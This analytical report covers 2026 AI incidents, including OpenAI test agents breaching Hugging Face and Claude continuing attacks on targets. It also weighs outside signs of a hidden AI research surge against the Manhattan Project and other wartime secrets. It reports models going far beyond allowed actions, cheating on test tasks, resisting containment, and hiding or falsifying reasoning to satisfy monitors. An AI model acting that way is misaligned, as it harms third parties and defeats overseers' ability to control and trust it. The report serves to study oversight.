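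By the time outsiders understood what had gone wrong, the developer could therefore be using a much stronger model. Withdrawing the OpenAI prototype took some effort even at the actual pace of AI development in 2026. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model on 25 July and had to do the same for other models derived from it. On 29 July, after staff had reported that all of these models were shut down, they found one more version still running. During an intelligence explosion, a developer might have to track down several generations of derived models, some of them already in use for its research.

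Delay also affects how well people understand an accident. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of an exercise. Six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

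The explanation of the internal research model's behavior changed in the same way. In July the behavior looked reassuring, because the model had stopped its attack once it concluded the target was real. But when researchers reran the model from points within the same record, it usually continued the attack. A developer that replaced its models every few weeks might never reach the second explanation.

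### What people learn from an accident

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. For example, Hugging Face wrote its notice about the breach believing that it was dealing with a human attacker's tool. The notice gave other companies sensible advice about defending themselves, such as having a capable model ready on their own machines for investigations, but it did not mention that a developer might have lost control of a test. If OpenAI had never connected the breach to its own model, it would probably have been remembered as an early case of AI-assisted crime.

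*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the objection further. It argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make clumsy mistakes beforehand, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then prepare for the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, developers could say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

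This objection is persuasive about the strongest systems but less so about earlier ones. A weak model can have the same tendencies as a strong one. OpenAI's agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and went far beyond what they were allowed to do, and a more skilled model with the same habit would be more dangerous. There may also be a period when models can do serious harm but cannot yet hide it well. With gradual release, the public would use such models for months, but in a confined surge they might exist for only a few weeks, inside one company, before more capable ones replaced them.

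*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, counts the Hugging Face breach among the less harmful AI incidents. It suggests that such incidents draw attention to the problem and could eventually produce enough political will to deal with it. But it warns that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that a smaller one may not come first.

### What companies and governments did

In response to the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its internal coding and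 training this way, but not the tests that led to the breach.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although OpenAI tested the system on a case whose outcome it already knew. Sabin reports that the company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. The delay did not last long, since Epoch AI included GPT-6.2 Astra in its November tests.

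Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day the search turned up the first suspicious records. It has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for the outside firms that test its unreleased models. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information. These real changes came within weeks, much as the warning-shot argument predicts. But both companies made their changes voluntarily, and either could reverse them without outside approval.

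In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach, and Sabin adds that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, which incident-reporting laws are partly meant to settle. Alabama's investigators could demand documents because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the breach public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could ask about the agents' messages in May.

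## The record of 2026 seen from outside: signs of unreleased capability

The public learned about OpenAI's research prototype only because its agents broke into another company. Without such an incident, outsiders have to infer unreleased capability from signs such as data centres, prices, products, published results, job changes and leaks. The events of 2026 are a fair test of how much these signs reveal, because they can now be compared with an estimate made from inside a developer. In November METR estimated from inside Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

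### What researchers proposed to measure

Two lists of indicators appeared early in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, came out of an expert workshop. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics, some for how much of the research AI does and others for whether people can still oversee it. The table sorts these 14 metrics by who can measure them.

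| Who can measure it | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, from public sources | Number of researchers; rough division of computing power |
| Outsiders, but only for models they can use | AI's performance on research tasks, alone and compared with people; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
| The developer, unless it shares the data | Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; AI's part in major decisions; what AI may do without approval; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research; tests of whether monitoring would catch such attempts; computing power's share of research spending |

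Most of the direct evidence of automation is in the third row. CSET rates the gap between internal and public models as one of the easier signs to collect, but only because a developer could disclose it, and CSET found such disclosures patchy. Developers have little reason to gather the data, much of it is commercially sensitive, and they may prefer to publish whatever impresses investors.

Data from inside a developer would not settle everything either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. If one human task is holding up all the rest, automating it could speed up progress enormously while the metrics barely move. At CSET's workshop, both the people who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could explain away evidence against their views.

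### Claude Mythos Preview and the pace of releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without making it generally available. An earlier leak had described a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis published after the announcement, tries to estimate the size of the advance from scores Anthropic published on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

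Anthropic's model scores had been rising along a nearly straight line. Opus 4.6, from 5 February, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic's estimate of how much steeper the line had become depends heavily on where the change is assumed to begin. If it begins at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, and the "eight months" in the title comes from this second estimate. One new model is too little data to choose between the two. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9 using several more models, so the lower of Anthropic's April estimates was about right.

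The cause was harder to see than the size. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on a measure where it had lagged.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large training run that it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
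- AI could be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks.
- AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Anthropic said that human research explained the gains it could identify, and that it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. But it admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information, while everyone else had to rely on the company's statement.

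Outsiders also overshot when they converted the jump into METR's time horizons. Todd's method gave Mythos Preview a horizon of around 40 hours at a 50% success rate, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. In November METR found that public models reached at most 27 hours. By then METR was using harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that neither extrapolation deserved much confidence.

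Opus 4.7, which Anthropic introduced nine days after announcing Mythos, is more telling because its score was on the old trend line. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos Preview, outsiders would have seen a product improving at its usual pace while the company already had a much better model.

A confined surge might not be visible in the pace of a developer's releases. The developer might release products a little more often, because better internal models make them easier to build, or less often, because it has moved staff and chips to research. Competition can also speed up or slow down releases. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, which felt to many people like an acceleration, but a company can always divide the same progress into smaller steps. Since the developer chooses what to release and when, it can easily hide a surge from anyone watching its releases.

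### What tests of public models reveal

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside measure of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

For spotting a surge, the doubling time of METR's time horizons matters more than their length in hours, and it is also the more robust figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled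 people, a possible bias that remains untested.

A steep time horizon curve doesn't necessarily mean AI is doing much research, because most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the newer tests, which call for judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

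*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on real internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. An outsider who relied on benchmarks alone could therefore raise a false alarm, and the data needed to correct it came from the companies, which chose to publish it.

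Early in 2026, the gap between the best public and internal models was fairly small. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public time horizon at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and the best internal one at 16 hours or more. If horizons double every four months, a 16-hour horizon is a little under two months ahead. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 1.5 hours for public models and three to four hours for internal ones, a gap of four to six months at the same doubling rate.

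These gaps are rough, because the plausible range for the 12-hour figure alone ran from 5 to 61 hours. METR also found on review that models had cheated in at least 16% of their apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automatic summary, reports that by 19 May none of the internal models was significantly ahead of the best publicly documented ones. "Documented" is broader than "released" because it would include Mythos Preview.

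Any participant could have left the exercise without METR telling the public. A developer with a much stronger model could have done so, and the published report would have covered only the other three.

Public test results also arrive late. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may not measure a model until some time after its release, and it doesn't measure some models at all. During an intelligence explosion confined to one developer, that developer would have replaced the model internally several times before its score appeared.

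### Buildings, chips and the share kept for research

Data centres are the hardest part of an AI company to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much power the largest sites can draw, and estimates the world's stock of AI chips from sales. Construction is slow, so outsiders can often see new capacity coming well before anyone uses it.

A surge driven by software may not change anything visible from outside. The developer in the worked case gets its entire speed-up from chips it already has. If it switches from using 60% of its computing power for customers and 40% for research to 30% and 70%, research gets 75% more computing power, but the buildings look the same from above and draw about as much electricity. Customers are less active at night, so a shift to research might flatten the daily pattern of power use. That change could be hard to detect, though, because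 developers can already fill the quiet hours with research jobs, and several companies may share a rented site.

How a developer divides its computing power would reveal more than the total. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest watching for growth in the amount that a developer's own staff and agents use, relative to the amount that serves customers. This comparison helps to distinguish automation from ordinary growth, although falling sales or a more efficient product could produce the same shift. Outsiders can estimate the division from a company's spending, but only roughly and usually long after the money is spent. The developer has exact figures but strong commercial reasons to keep them private.

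The rental price of chips is a less direct but faster clue. Chips should become more expensive as the AI workers running on them become more valuable. Todd says an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and thinks the price could approach $50 if AI could replace remote office workers. Rental prices rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, after usually falling by about 30% a year.

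A developer in a surge might well bid up the price of chips, since each chip would do more valuable research. But demand from millions of customers for coding agents would also raise the price, and there was plenty of that demand in spring 2026. A developer that only moved its own chips from one use to another might affect the market only by leaving customers to look for computing power elsewhere.

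### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

A proof is unusual evidence because mathematicians can check it without access to the model that found it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that both companies used unreleased models, and that Anthropic's was a "research" version of Claude.

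These results are strong evidence that the two developers had models with remarkable mathematical ability, but weaker evidence of a surge in AI research, because skill at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to that work. Outsiders also can't tell from the proofs how much computing power or human guidance went into them, or how long the developers had been using the models internally.

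A developer can conceal this sign by leaving the results unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 results known because they wanted credit for them, which a company hiding a surge would have to give up. Some of its researchers might object, since a person gains a great deal from announcing a famous theorem. But less conspicuous results, such as a better training method, would be easy to keep secret and would matter more to the surge.

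### Hiring, departures and financial filings

If AI took over a developer's research, the company might hire fewer people. CSET gives the example of a developer that lays off junior research engineers and hires senior scientists instead. Outsiders can follow such changes through job advertisements and professional networking sites, though a pattern may take months to appear.

Headcount can also rise as automation advances. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that people become more valuable while they still do the tasks that limit overall progress. Something like this probably happened at Anthropic, where hiring seems to have contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. An observer waiting for job cuts would have concluded that nothing was happening. In a very fast surge, AI systems might sideline employees before the company had time to change its hiring.

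Departures are just as hard to interpret. A researcher may leave because of something alarming inside the company, a better offer, a quarrel or the money from a share sale. A departure is informative mainly when the researcher explains it, which confidentiality agreements can prevent.

Financial filings are more reliable because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic made one of the clearest disclosures of 2026 in its amended prospectus, where it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Filings could also include the share of research spending that goes to computing power. That share should rise as AI replaces human work, but larger training runs or more expensive chips would also raise it. Filings typically appear weeks or months after the events they describe.

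Revenue, the figure investors watch most closely, could mislead anyone looking for a surge in capability confined inside one developer. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in three months. This growth was good evidence that released models had become more useful. But a developer that moved its chips from serving customers to research might report slower growth, which would look to investors like a product in trouble.

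### Leaks and silence

On 24 November Axios published the year's most direct report about unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

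Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favoured a compromise in which the companies would keep the strongest models internal and give outsiders only products built with them. This would confine the models by policy, for safety reasons. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

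The report is unlikely to be a complete invention, since it has so many sources at two companies and neither company's reply disputed the gap. But it gives no test scores or dates to show whether "far more powerful" means three months of progress or a year. Some sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to talk and may also have affected what they emphasised. The leak also came fairly late, since Anthropic had already disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model stronger than its best product.

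Leaks would be the hardest sign for a developer to prevent, but it could make them rarer by telling fewer people, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a small group might be able to run the company's most important project.

A developer's silence can be informative when it stops publishing something it used to publish. During the Second World War, physicists noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared, and this stood out because physicists normally published their findings. AI developers already withhold a great deal, so their silence is less informative. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, many leading developers stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. That was more than a year before the acceleration METR measured, so commercial rivalry is a better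 explanation than a hidden surge. A careful developer could also keep publishing minor papers and withhold only the important ones.

### How the signs compare

The ratings below are judgements based on how each sign behaved in 2026 and how a secretive developer could affect it.

| Sign | Lag | Ambiguity | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites and power draw | Early warning of new capacity, none of how the developer uses it | Very high | Buildings are hard to hide, their use is easy |
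| Share of computing power kept for research | Months or more | High | Easy |
| Rental price of chips | Weeks | High | Moderate |
| Pace of releases | Months | High | Very easy |
| Tests of public models | Weeks to months after release | Moderate | Easy, by selling weaker models |
| Results from unreleased models | Unknown | Moderate | Very easy |
| Hiring and departures | Months | High | Moderate |
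| Financial filings | Weeks to months | Moderate | Hard for a public company, easy for a private one |
| Leaks to the press | Days to months | Moderate | Hard |
| Silence | Short, if anyone notices | Very high | Easy |

By 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's threshold, an attentive outsider had reason to suspect an acceleration. The best evidence was the April index scores, the survey in which staff reported working four times as productively, and the June figures on how much code AI was writing. Anthropic had published all of it voluntarily. Without it, the outsider would have seen expensive chips, fast-growing revenue and an Opus 4.7 that was on trend, all of which would also fit an ordinary commercial boom.

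Even with Anthropic's figures, well-informed people underestimated what was happening. In the spring Todd accepted an estimate that AI was making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That may have been right then, but the outside signs gave little idea of how quickly the speedup was changing. Even Davidson, who had modelled such surges at Forethought, concluded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised before reading METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thought the doubling had been obvious, but said the report had led many people to expect full automation sooner. It would not have moved so many if the outside signs had been clear.

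More striking signs came in the autumn, with the mathematical results and then the Axios report. More than four months passed between 15 July and 24 November, which would amount to about 17 months of progress at the worked case's fourfold speed-up.

The outside signs alone would therefore not have revealed the acceleration in time, and they would have been less useful still if a developer had been trying to hide an acceleration. Such a developer could suppress or obscure nearly every sign in the table. The main exception is leaks, which depend on enough employees knowing about the model and being willing to talk.

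## The atomic bomb, codebreaking and other secret wartime programmes

Governments have several times kept a major technical advance secret for years, and historians can now see from the archives who knew about it and which clues reached outsiders. The largest example is the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A small group knew of the advance while the public and most of the government did not, as in an intelligence explosion confined inside a single AI developer.

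### Half a million workers

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reproduces the short note of 11 March 1942 in which President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the atomic bomb project. The public first heard of it on 6 August 1945, almost three years and five months later. General Leslie Groves, who led it, estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that each bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The heaviest conventional bombs of the war weighed about ten tons, so even the lower figure was roughly a 500-fold increase.

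*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the project grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 workers in June 1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had taken part by August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the country spent on the war, and most of this paid for factories. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein calculates that 63% of the money went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced enriched uranium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most.

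The atomic bomb could be kept secret while many people worked on it because few of them knew what it was. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army gave each person only the information their job required. It divided up blueprints so that nobody could learn much from a single one, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers did not know what their own plant made, and managers at one uranium plant gave them a plausible but false explanation.

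Information still leaked often. Aftergood (2014) reports in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who should not have had it. Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A person who had only one of these fragments could rarely learn much from it.

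### What Congress knew when it voted the money

At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project out of money that Congress had voted for its engineers. By early 1944 project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to take from those funds. Roosevelt told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February Stimson and two colleagues explained the bomb, its likely power and its cost to three leaders of the House. In June Stimson told four senators. All seven promised to support the project and keep it secret, and the other 524 members of Congress voted on the money without knowing what it was for.

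The reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the 1944 bill provided $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and that she found nobody asking about it when she read the floor debates. Speaker Sam Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the seven talking to a journalist and had persuaded the journalist, as a good American, not to write the story. Edmondson's research needs some caution, because the historian Barton Bernstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), found errors in her original article and objected that most of it had long been known. The official history supports the main point, that party leaders passed the money on trust.

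In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary, described a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the atomic bomb project. Constituents had told members about a mysterious project with 120,000 workers, and about waste and expensive housing. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, and had then declined to answer several questions. He told three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself.

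One of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. But Engel agreed not to oppose the money on the House floor only after Stimson promised him a visit to some of the sites. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back convinced that the money had been well spent. Engel had no right to the information, but the War Department compromised because it needed his cooperation on the budget.

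### Truman learned after he became president

As a senator, Harry Truman came close to learning the secret when he ran a committee that looked for waste in war spending. The committee decided to visit the project's site at Pasco in Washington State, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium. The War Department refused to allow the visit, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt still did not tell him about the project.

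Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman first learned of the project the next day, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, but he learned very little then. On 24 April Stimson wrote to ask for a meeting on "a highly secret matter" that he had mentioned earlier but not pressed (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). Truman had his first full briefing the next day, almost two weeks after he took office. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* says that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Groves brought a 23-page report. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers.

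Fifteen weeks later the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Wellerstein thinks Truman had misunderstood important parts of the plan. In his journal for 25 July, Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", and Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, takes this as a sincere mistake. It is also unclear whether Truman realised that two bombs would fall in quick succession. On 10 August, the day after the second destroyed much of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

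Truman therefore had complete authority over the project before he knew what it was, and probably before he understood how the military meant to use the bomb. The people briefing him had worked on it for years and wanted it to continue. A president who first heard of an AI surge in its fifth month would be in a similar position, with even less time to learn enough to judge the developer's claims for himself.

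### Soviet spies and German ignorance

Joseph Stalin knew of the Manhattan Project more than two years before Truman did. Stalin began a small programme to build a bomb in late 1942 or early 1943, partly because of intelligence reports about the American and British work, according to an archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director.

American counterintelligence caught some of the spies. It broke up a group at the radiation laboratory in Berkeley in 1943 and found another Soviet agent's contacts in Chicago in 1944. But it did not learn about the most valuable spying, at Los Alamos, until after the war. Until then, officials believed they had succeeded. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the project's internal history from 1944, whose writers felt that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any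 substantial amount of Project information".

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. HISTORY.com's *Truman hints to Stalin about a new weapon “of unusual destructive force”* (2009) calls this a hint, but Stalin already knew about the bomb. Most Americans did not learn of it until 13 days later.

Germany learned almost nothing about the project, which was meant to forestall a German bomb. American security officers found no Axis espionage against it, but this is weak evidence, since the same officers missed the spies at Los Alamos. The reaction of ten captured German physicists is stronger evidence. Britain was holding them in a country house with microphones in the rooms when the news of Hiroshima arrived, and Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent, at first refused to believe it. The Allies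 also knew little about the German programme. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) says that Germany had made little progress towards a bomb, but the Allies went on fearing a German one for about two years, until 1944.

### Clues that outsiders found

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme. The gap arose because a committee of the National Research Council had, from April 1940, persuaded most American physicists to withhold papers on uranium fission.

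Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew the field well enough to expect papers that never appeared. He could infer from the silence that work was going on, but not how far it had got, and the silence looked the same for the small German effort as for the huge American one. His letter did not change Soviet policy by itself. Spies in Britain had reported on bomb research in 1941, and Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

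In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about Los Alamos, which John Raper of the paper had come across on holiday in New Mexico. The article, which Restricted Data reprints, described a "forbidden city" under a "2nd Einstein", but Raper had not discovered what the laboratory was making. The article alarmed the censors, but other newspapers did not pursue the story. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship had asked editors to print nothing about atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium, and they nearly always complied.

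The same month, the magazine *Astounding* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb. Security officers called on the editor, John W. Campbell, who persuaded them that Cartmill had used only material from public libraries. The SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* confirms that this was true. The principle of the bomb was public knowledge by 1940. The secret was that a government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on making one, and Cartmill had no evidence of that. Articles today that correctly describe how AI might automate AI research are likewise not evidence that a developer is secretly doing it.

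The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, left traces that the Army could not control. Radioactive dust reached the Wabash River in Indiana and contaminated cardboard that a mill there made for packing Kodak's photographic film, which then developed fogged spots. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, J. H. Webb, a Kodak employee, investigated the spots, and his measurements ruled out the naturally radioactive materials that had caused earlier trouble. But the mill had made the cardboard on 6 August, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, and the spots took about two weeks to appear, too late to give away the secret.

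Secrecy was also looser in some circles than the official account suggests. The wartime director of censorship called the bomb the best-kept single secret of the war, but History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. The rumours gave Congress reason to be suspicious but too little to act on.

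### Four other secrets

The bomb was unusual in its cost and in how suddenly the secret ended, when the White House press office handed out a statement (reprinted in *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*, *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 2006). Other secret programmes varied widely in the size of their staff, the kind of advances they made and how those advances became public.

| Programme | Size of the hidden advance | Who did not know, and for how long | What ended the secrecy |
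|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States | At least a 500-fold increase in the power of one bomb | The public, for over three years | The government's announcement after Hiroshima |
| Codebreaking, Britain and the United States | Regular access to German messages, and electronic computing two years ahead of the first public machine | Germany, throughout the war; the public, for about 30 years | Memoirs in the 1970s |
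| Proximity fuze, Britain and the United States | Anti-aircraft shells several times as effective | The public, for about five years | An announcement after Japan's surrender |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | Three to four years ahead of university research | The public, for more than 20 years | Independent discovery, then disclosure in 1997 |
| First atomic test, Soviet Union | A bomb one to four years earlier than US intelligence expected | US officials, for days; the public, for under a month | Air sampling by US aircraft |

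British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, with help from the Americans and, earlier, the Poles, read large amounts of German military traffic. Close to 10,000 people worked there by the end of the war, and hardly any of them talked about it for decades. From early 1944 they used Colossus, an electronic machine that helped break the cipher of the German high command. The public first saw an electronic computer of similar scale in February 1946, when the US Army unveiled ENIAC. Histories of computing left Colossus out for the next 30 years.

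Acting on decrypted messages risked revealing to the Germans that the Allies had broken their codes. When a message revealed a ship's position, Allied commanders often sent an aircraft to fly over the ship before attacking, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. The Allies gave up some of the secret's benefit to keep the rest, as the developer in the worked case would if it sold models only slightly better than its rival's.

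The proximity fuze, a tiny radio set inside a shell, made the shell explode when it came near an aircraft. American factories produced more than 20 million of them. The secret survived production on this scale partly because the military restricted where the fuzes could be fired. Until late 1944 the Allies mostly used them over the sea or their own territory, where the enemy could not pick up a shell that had failed to explode. This is a rare case of a secret that lasted while its owner openly used the product against people who had every reason to study it.

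Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and it now protects most internet traffic. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. The work required no factories and very few people. University researchers in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, without knowing that GCHQ had already discovered them.

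GCHQ kept secret until 1997 that it had discovered public-key cryptography first, but its advantage had ended 20 years earlier. An AI developer could likewise keep a training method secret indefinitely and still lose its advantage once a rival found the same method. GCHQ also made little use of the discovery while it was ahead, whereas a developer would use a better research model immediately to build the next one.

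The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Flyorov was there, according to the Nuclear Museum. Moscow did not announce the test, but on 3 September an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive particles, and on 23 September Truman told the public about the test. In July the CIA had judged that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most likely date was mid-1953.

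American intelligence misjudged the pace of the Soviet programme by several years but detected its first bomb test within a week. The Air Force was already collecting air samples before the test, and any bomb tested in the open air releases radioactive particles. Kodak had found the same kind of evidence by accident in 1945. A software-driven surge in AI research would leave no comparable trace in the air.

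### How well the comparison fits an AI developer

Several writers on AI have used the Manhattan Project as a model or a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government project to build superintelligence, uses it in *Situational Awareness* to argue that withholding a single result can delay a rival by years. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and, at the physicist Leo Szilard's urging, did not publish the result. German physicists had made a faulty measurement and had no published figure to correct it, so they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered to the German programme.

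Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals would accept the result instead of acting to prevent it. In the 1940s, that assumption held for Germany only because it did not know about the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union found out and used what it learned to build its own bomb.

The history supports the claim that a large advance can stay hidden from a public and its legislature for years. The most relevant point for AI is that people could see a lot without learning the secret. Members of Congress knew about the land, the housing, the number of workers and eventually the total cost. Outsiders know similar things about AI developers' data centres, and can infer equally little from them about what goes on inside. A confined surge would also need to stay secret for much less time. The developer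 in the worked case makes two years of progress in six months, and all the secrets in the table except the Soviet test lasted far longer than six months.

But these were state programmes, and the wartime ones had powers that no company has. Los Alamos censored its staff's mail. The Army drafted some suspected spies at Berkeley and posted them where it could watch them. When a reserve officer took secret papers from the Chicago laboratory, the Army transferred him to the Pacific. Security staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and examined contractors' share registrations with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2026, by contrast, no official was there to remove the sentence in Anthropic's amended prospectus announcing that the company had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

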